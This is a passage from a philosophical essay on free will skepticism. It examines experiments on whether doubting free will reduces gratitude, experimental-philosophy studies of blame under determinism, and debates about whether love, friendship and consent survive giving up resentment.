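In the last experiment, 64 people recruited online read one of the two essays and then imagined that a stranger in a shop had given them the change they were short of. Gratitude averaged 65 out of 100 after the essay against free will and 78 after the other. The first group also thought the stranger had less free will and was less sincere. The results fit the idea that people who doubt free will in general come to doubt the stranger's freedom, then the stranger's sincerity, and so feel less grateful. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the analysis can't establish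 the order. Someone who feels ungrateful for another reason may think worse of the stranger as a result.

MacKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, but argue that several studies with similar results should ease the worry. This is less reassuring than it sounds because all three results fell just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The probabilities of getting differences this large by chance were about 0.03, 0.045 and 0.027, whereas experiments on a real effect usually produce some results far below the threshold.

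### What the meta-analysis leaves

Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. They found that essays and sentences of this kind do change the belief, but only by about 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who had read against free will believed in it less than about 61 per cent of the comparison group did, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The change was also smaller at the end of an experiment than immediately after the reading, which fits how the difference in gratitude faded over the three events.

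It is much less clear whether this small change affects anything else. Experiments on helping, aggression, cheating and prejudice at first seemed to show that people behave worse when they doubt free will. But most of this effect came from small studies, and it disappeared when Genschow and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only if they find an effect. They also found no reliable effect on cheating or conformity when they analyzed each separately. In the nine experiments on punishment, the closest of these topics to resentment, people who had read arguments against free will were slightly more lenient, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

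The three experiments on gratitude were among 49 that Genschow and colleagues examined with a method called p-curve. The p-values in a set of significant results should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if none of the effects is real, but more of them should be close to 0 if some are. The spread was almost even. The main test suggested that at least one effect was real, but it no longer did when the single strongest result was removed.

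Genschow and colleagues stress that they have not shown that such effects don't exist, and they list gratitude among the outcomes with too few experiments to assess separately. MacKenzie's finding may therefore be true, but it is based on 156 people in three experiments, in a field where many similar findings have not held up.

It's also unclear which belief the essays change. They weaken belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, at least as much as they weaken belief in free will. For instance, the essay against free will in the last two gratitude experiments described everything people do as the product of simple physical processes in their brains. Someone who reads this may begin to see a helpful stranger as a kind of machine, though skeptics such as Parfit and Pereboom don't think of people that way. Belief in dualism may matter for helping too. FORRT's *Prosocial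 Benefits of Feeling Free* reports that when Genschow repeated some earlier research on helping in 2023, belief in free will again went with willingness to help, but belief in dualism predicted helping best.

### Why a link would not settle the matter

If much larger experiments confirmed that people become less grateful when they doubt free will, a skeptic might take this as evidence that gratitude presupposes free will and is therefore unjustified.

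But people can stop feeling something for a bad reason. If Omar read that kindness is a matter of brain chemistry and felt less grateful to Mei, it wouldn't follow that he had less to thank her for. To know whether he did, we would have to know what he had concluded about her and whether it was true. The participants in these experiments apparently concluded that the benefactor was less sincere. In the last experiment, they agreed less strongly with statements such as "The person just genuinely wanted to help". Determinism doesn't imply that any such statement is false.

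MacKenzie and colleagues take insincerity to mean that the participants saw the favour as less voluntary, not as selfish. But this doesn't help the skeptic much, because Mei acted voluntarily in the ordinary sense whether or not she created her own character. If anything, the finding suggests that gratitude follows people's beliefs about good will, as it should if good will makes gratitude fitting. It also suggests that the essays gave some readers a false belief about good will.

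The participants weren't really skeptics either. In the experiment with the writing task, those who had read the essay against free will still rated their belief in free will at 6.3 out of 9, compared with 7.5 in the other group. They may have had slight doubts without thinking through what skepticism implies. MacKenzie and colleagues say that their work contributes nothing to the debate about whether free will exists. Likewise, a finding that committed skeptics are just as grateful as everyone else wouldn't show that their gratitude is justified.

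### What ordinary people require of a responsible person

Galen Strawson thinks most people believe in the kind of responsibility that requires self-creation. When the psychologists Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked Americans in 2010 what free will is, 65 per cent mentioned the ability to make choices, as MacKenzie and colleagues report. A third mentioned doing what you want, and 29 per cent mentioned acting without internal or external constraints. None of these requires anyone to have made her own character, though people may not mention everything they assume.

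Philosophers have therefore asked people to judge specific cases. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues told participants about a supercomputer that deduces from the laws of nature, long before a man named Jeremy is born, exactly what he will do. When Jeremy robs a bank, 83 per cent still thought he was blameworthy, and when he saves a child, 88 per cent thought he deserved praise.

In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe showed that people's judgments about whether determinism rules out moral responsibility depend heavily on how the question is asked. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked one group whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so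 that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that strong emotions distort people's judgment about Bill. They tested this by asking about two other men in Universe A. Of those who read about a rapist, 64 per cent held him fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said the same about a man who cheats on his taxes. If Nichols and Knobe are right, Omar's anger makes him a poor judge of whether Dana is responsible. But when Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined the later studies in 2014, they found that emotion had little effect on such judgments.

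The abstract answers may not be reliable either. Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that many people who deny responsibility in Universe A also think that what a person wants or decides there has no effect on what he does. They are confusing determinism with fatalism, as Parfit accused Kant of doing. Critics of Nahmias have found the opposite mistake among people who think that determinism leaves responsibility intact. Many of them seem to imagine that the person could still have decided differently even if everything before the decision had been the same, which means they haven't accepted that his world is deterministic.

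These studies are about determinism, but Parfit's premise is about being responsible for how we are. Manipulation cases come closer to it. Most people agree that a brainwashed man isn't free. Skeptics say this is because he isn't the ultimate source of his acts, while many compatibilists say it is because the brainwashing damaged his mind. Chandra Sripada tested the two explanations in 2012, and the results favoured the compatibilists. Murray and Tania Lombrozo later found that manipulation reduces people's judgments of responsibility most when it bypasses the victim's own thinking.

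This is awkward for Pereboom, because he designed his stories so that the neuroscientists leave Professor Plum's ability to reason intact. If most people excuse brainwashed victims because their reasoning is damaged, their reaction gives little support to the claim that Plum is innocent too. Pereboom could answer that people's verdicts may rest on a principle they don't recognise. Still, the evidence makes it hard to claim that ordinary blame and praise obviously assume ultimate sourcehood. Many people accept something like the skeptic's demand when the question is abstract, but ignore it when they have a particular person in mind.

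### Love and friendship

Even someone convinced that the reactive attitudes are unjustified might want to know what we would lose by giving them up. Susan Wolf thinks the loss would be dreadful. She allows that people without these attitudes could still find one another amusing or useful, and could find one another's company soothing, like a favourite song. But they would choose their friends much as they choose furniture, for comfort and usefulness, and she thinks their world would be cold and lonely.

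Seth Shabo gives a more exact reason for thinking so. Friends and lovers take each other's attitudes personally. Suppose that Mei, a year after helping Omar, amuses guests at a party by reading aloud a letter in which he told her how ashamed he was to be unemployed. If Omar cares how Mei regards him, as friends do, this will hurt him. Shabo thinks that anyone who cares in this way is liable to resentment, so we can't get rid of that liability while keeping the love.

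Per-Erik Milam denies this. He thinks that people who give up the reactive attitudes can still take things personally, and that some valuable relationships may not require taking things personally. He also thinks that defenders of the reactive attitudes underrate other moral emotions. Omar could be hurt and saddened that Mei, of all people, thought so little of his trust. He could tell her so, and they might be closer afterwards. Pereboom, who holds a similar view, points out that love often doesn't depend on anyone's deserving it, as when parents love a newborn child.

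The example of parents is less helpful than it seems, because P. F. Strawson's claim was only about love between adults. Milam's point about hurt is stronger, but Strawson counted hurt feelings among the reactive attitudes. If Omar is hurt by Mei's disregard and wants her to acknowledge it, he has kept most of what Strawson was describing. Shabo and Milam disagree about whether he could feel all this without ever being angry with her. That seems possible on one occasion, but it's harder to believe of a friendship that lasts forty years. Parfit doesn't have to take a side, since he ruled out only ill will.

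Sommers, who thinks resentment is unjustified, describes what living without it would be like. In one of his examples, Sally, a free will skeptic, is annoyed that her husband leaves his underwear on the bedroom floor. She complains to change what he does next, since she no longer thinks he deserves blame for what he has already done. Another skeptic, Jack, learns that his wife has left the Christmas party with a colleague. At first he is as jealous and resentful as anyone else would be. After a few days he reflects that her decision and his own past behaviour both came from causes that neither of them had ultimately chosen. His hatred fades sooner than it otherwise would have, though he may still leave her.

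Sommers expects readers to find Jack cold, but replies that Jack would also see the absurdity of his situation sooner than a man obsessed with blame would. Friends often ask Sommers what his wife thinks of his views. He answers that she agrees with them, and that he would compare his marriage, including its fights, with that of any couple who believe in free will.

Sommers's marriage is some evidence that a person can deny free will and love his wife. It's weaker evidence that love can survive without resentment, since Jack feels plenty of it. Sommers also allows that a snide remark in the heat of the moment may sometimes be the best way to make a point, and objects only to resentment that people hold on to and encourage. Many believers in free will would give the same advice, and would agree with him about bringing up children, at least until the children are teenagers. When he was eight,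 his parents smacked him for selling T-shirts door to door to strangers. They didn't think he deserved it, and only wanted to make sure he never did it again.

Teenagers are a harder case for Sommers. In one of his examples, a skeptic named Lily discovers that her thirteen-year-old son Max has stolen from his grandfather's shop. She wants Max to keep feeling guilty, because the memory may stop him from stealing again, and he might feel less guilty if she told him that no one deserves blame. Sommers thinks she may be wise to keep her philosophy from him until he is older, and compares her to an atheist who takes his daughter to temple. But if Lily's relationship with Max goes better when he believes something she thinks is false, that is a disadvantage of her view, even if it lasts only a few years.

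D. Justin Coates thinks hard incompatibilism threatens more than emotions such as resentment and gratitude. He argues that if it is true, we can't make sense of binding promises, the importance of consent, or what is wrong with interfering in people's lives for their own good. Suppose Mei decides against an operation that would probably help her, and Omar is tempted to trick her into having it. We think he should respect her decision because it's hers. But if she owes every value behind it to causes she didn't control, it may seem less clear why her decision should have this authority.

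If Coates is right, skeptics lose far more than resentment, since friends constantly rely on each other's promises and respect each other's refusals. But we normally judge whether consent is valid without asking where a person's values came from. The surgeon asks whether Mei understands the risks, whether anyone is pressing her and whether she is fit to decide. Skeptics accept that people differ in these ways. They also accept that Mei's decision expresses what she cares about, and overriding it would hurt and insult her whether or not she chose to care about those things. This seems enough to make tricking her wrong. It's less clear that it explains why Omar should keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good, but that is hard to explain on other views of free will too.

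### How skeptics find their lives

Most psychological studies of disbelief in free will use ordinary people who have just read an essay. St Quinton (2024), in *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory*, looked for people who already held the philosophical view. In the first of three studies, 220 people from social media and online free will forums read a definition of a free will skeptic and said whether they agreed with it. The 105 who did and the 115 who didn't then answered standard questions about how meaningful and satisfying their lives were.

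The skeptics averaged 3.95 for meaning and 3.98 for satisfaction on scales from 1 to 7, and the others averaged 4.34 and 4.37. A second study compared 87 skeptics with 99 other people, whom St Quinton recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks. The skeptics scored 3.80 for meaning and 3.68 for satisfaction, and the others scored 4.06 and 3.93. None of these differences was statistically significant, and St Quinton concludes that the two groups see their lives similarly.

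That is a little too strong, because the skeptics scored lower on both measures in both studies, by between a seventh and a fifth of a standard deviation, and the groups were too small to detect differences of that size reliably. The studies make it unlikely that skepticism ruins people's lives, but they don't rule out a modest harm. *The Freedom to Pursue Happiness* reports that Chinese adolescents who believe more strongly in free will are more satisfied with their lives, though a sense of personal control might explain that too.

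St Quinton's third study compared free will skeptics with a control group and with people who had been through an experiment designed to make them doubt free will. The skeptics found their lives more meaningful and satisfying than the people who had been through the experiment did, and no less so than the control group. This is a further reason not to judge what skepticism is like from people who have only just been prompted to doubt free will. But the skeptics may be an unusual group, because people whom skepticism makes miserable may reject it or stop thinking about it.

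The questions about meaning and satisfaction also don't measure how skeptics treat their friends or whether they have stopped resenting anyone. Many of them may be like Jack, who accepts the arguments and still spends several days hating his wife.
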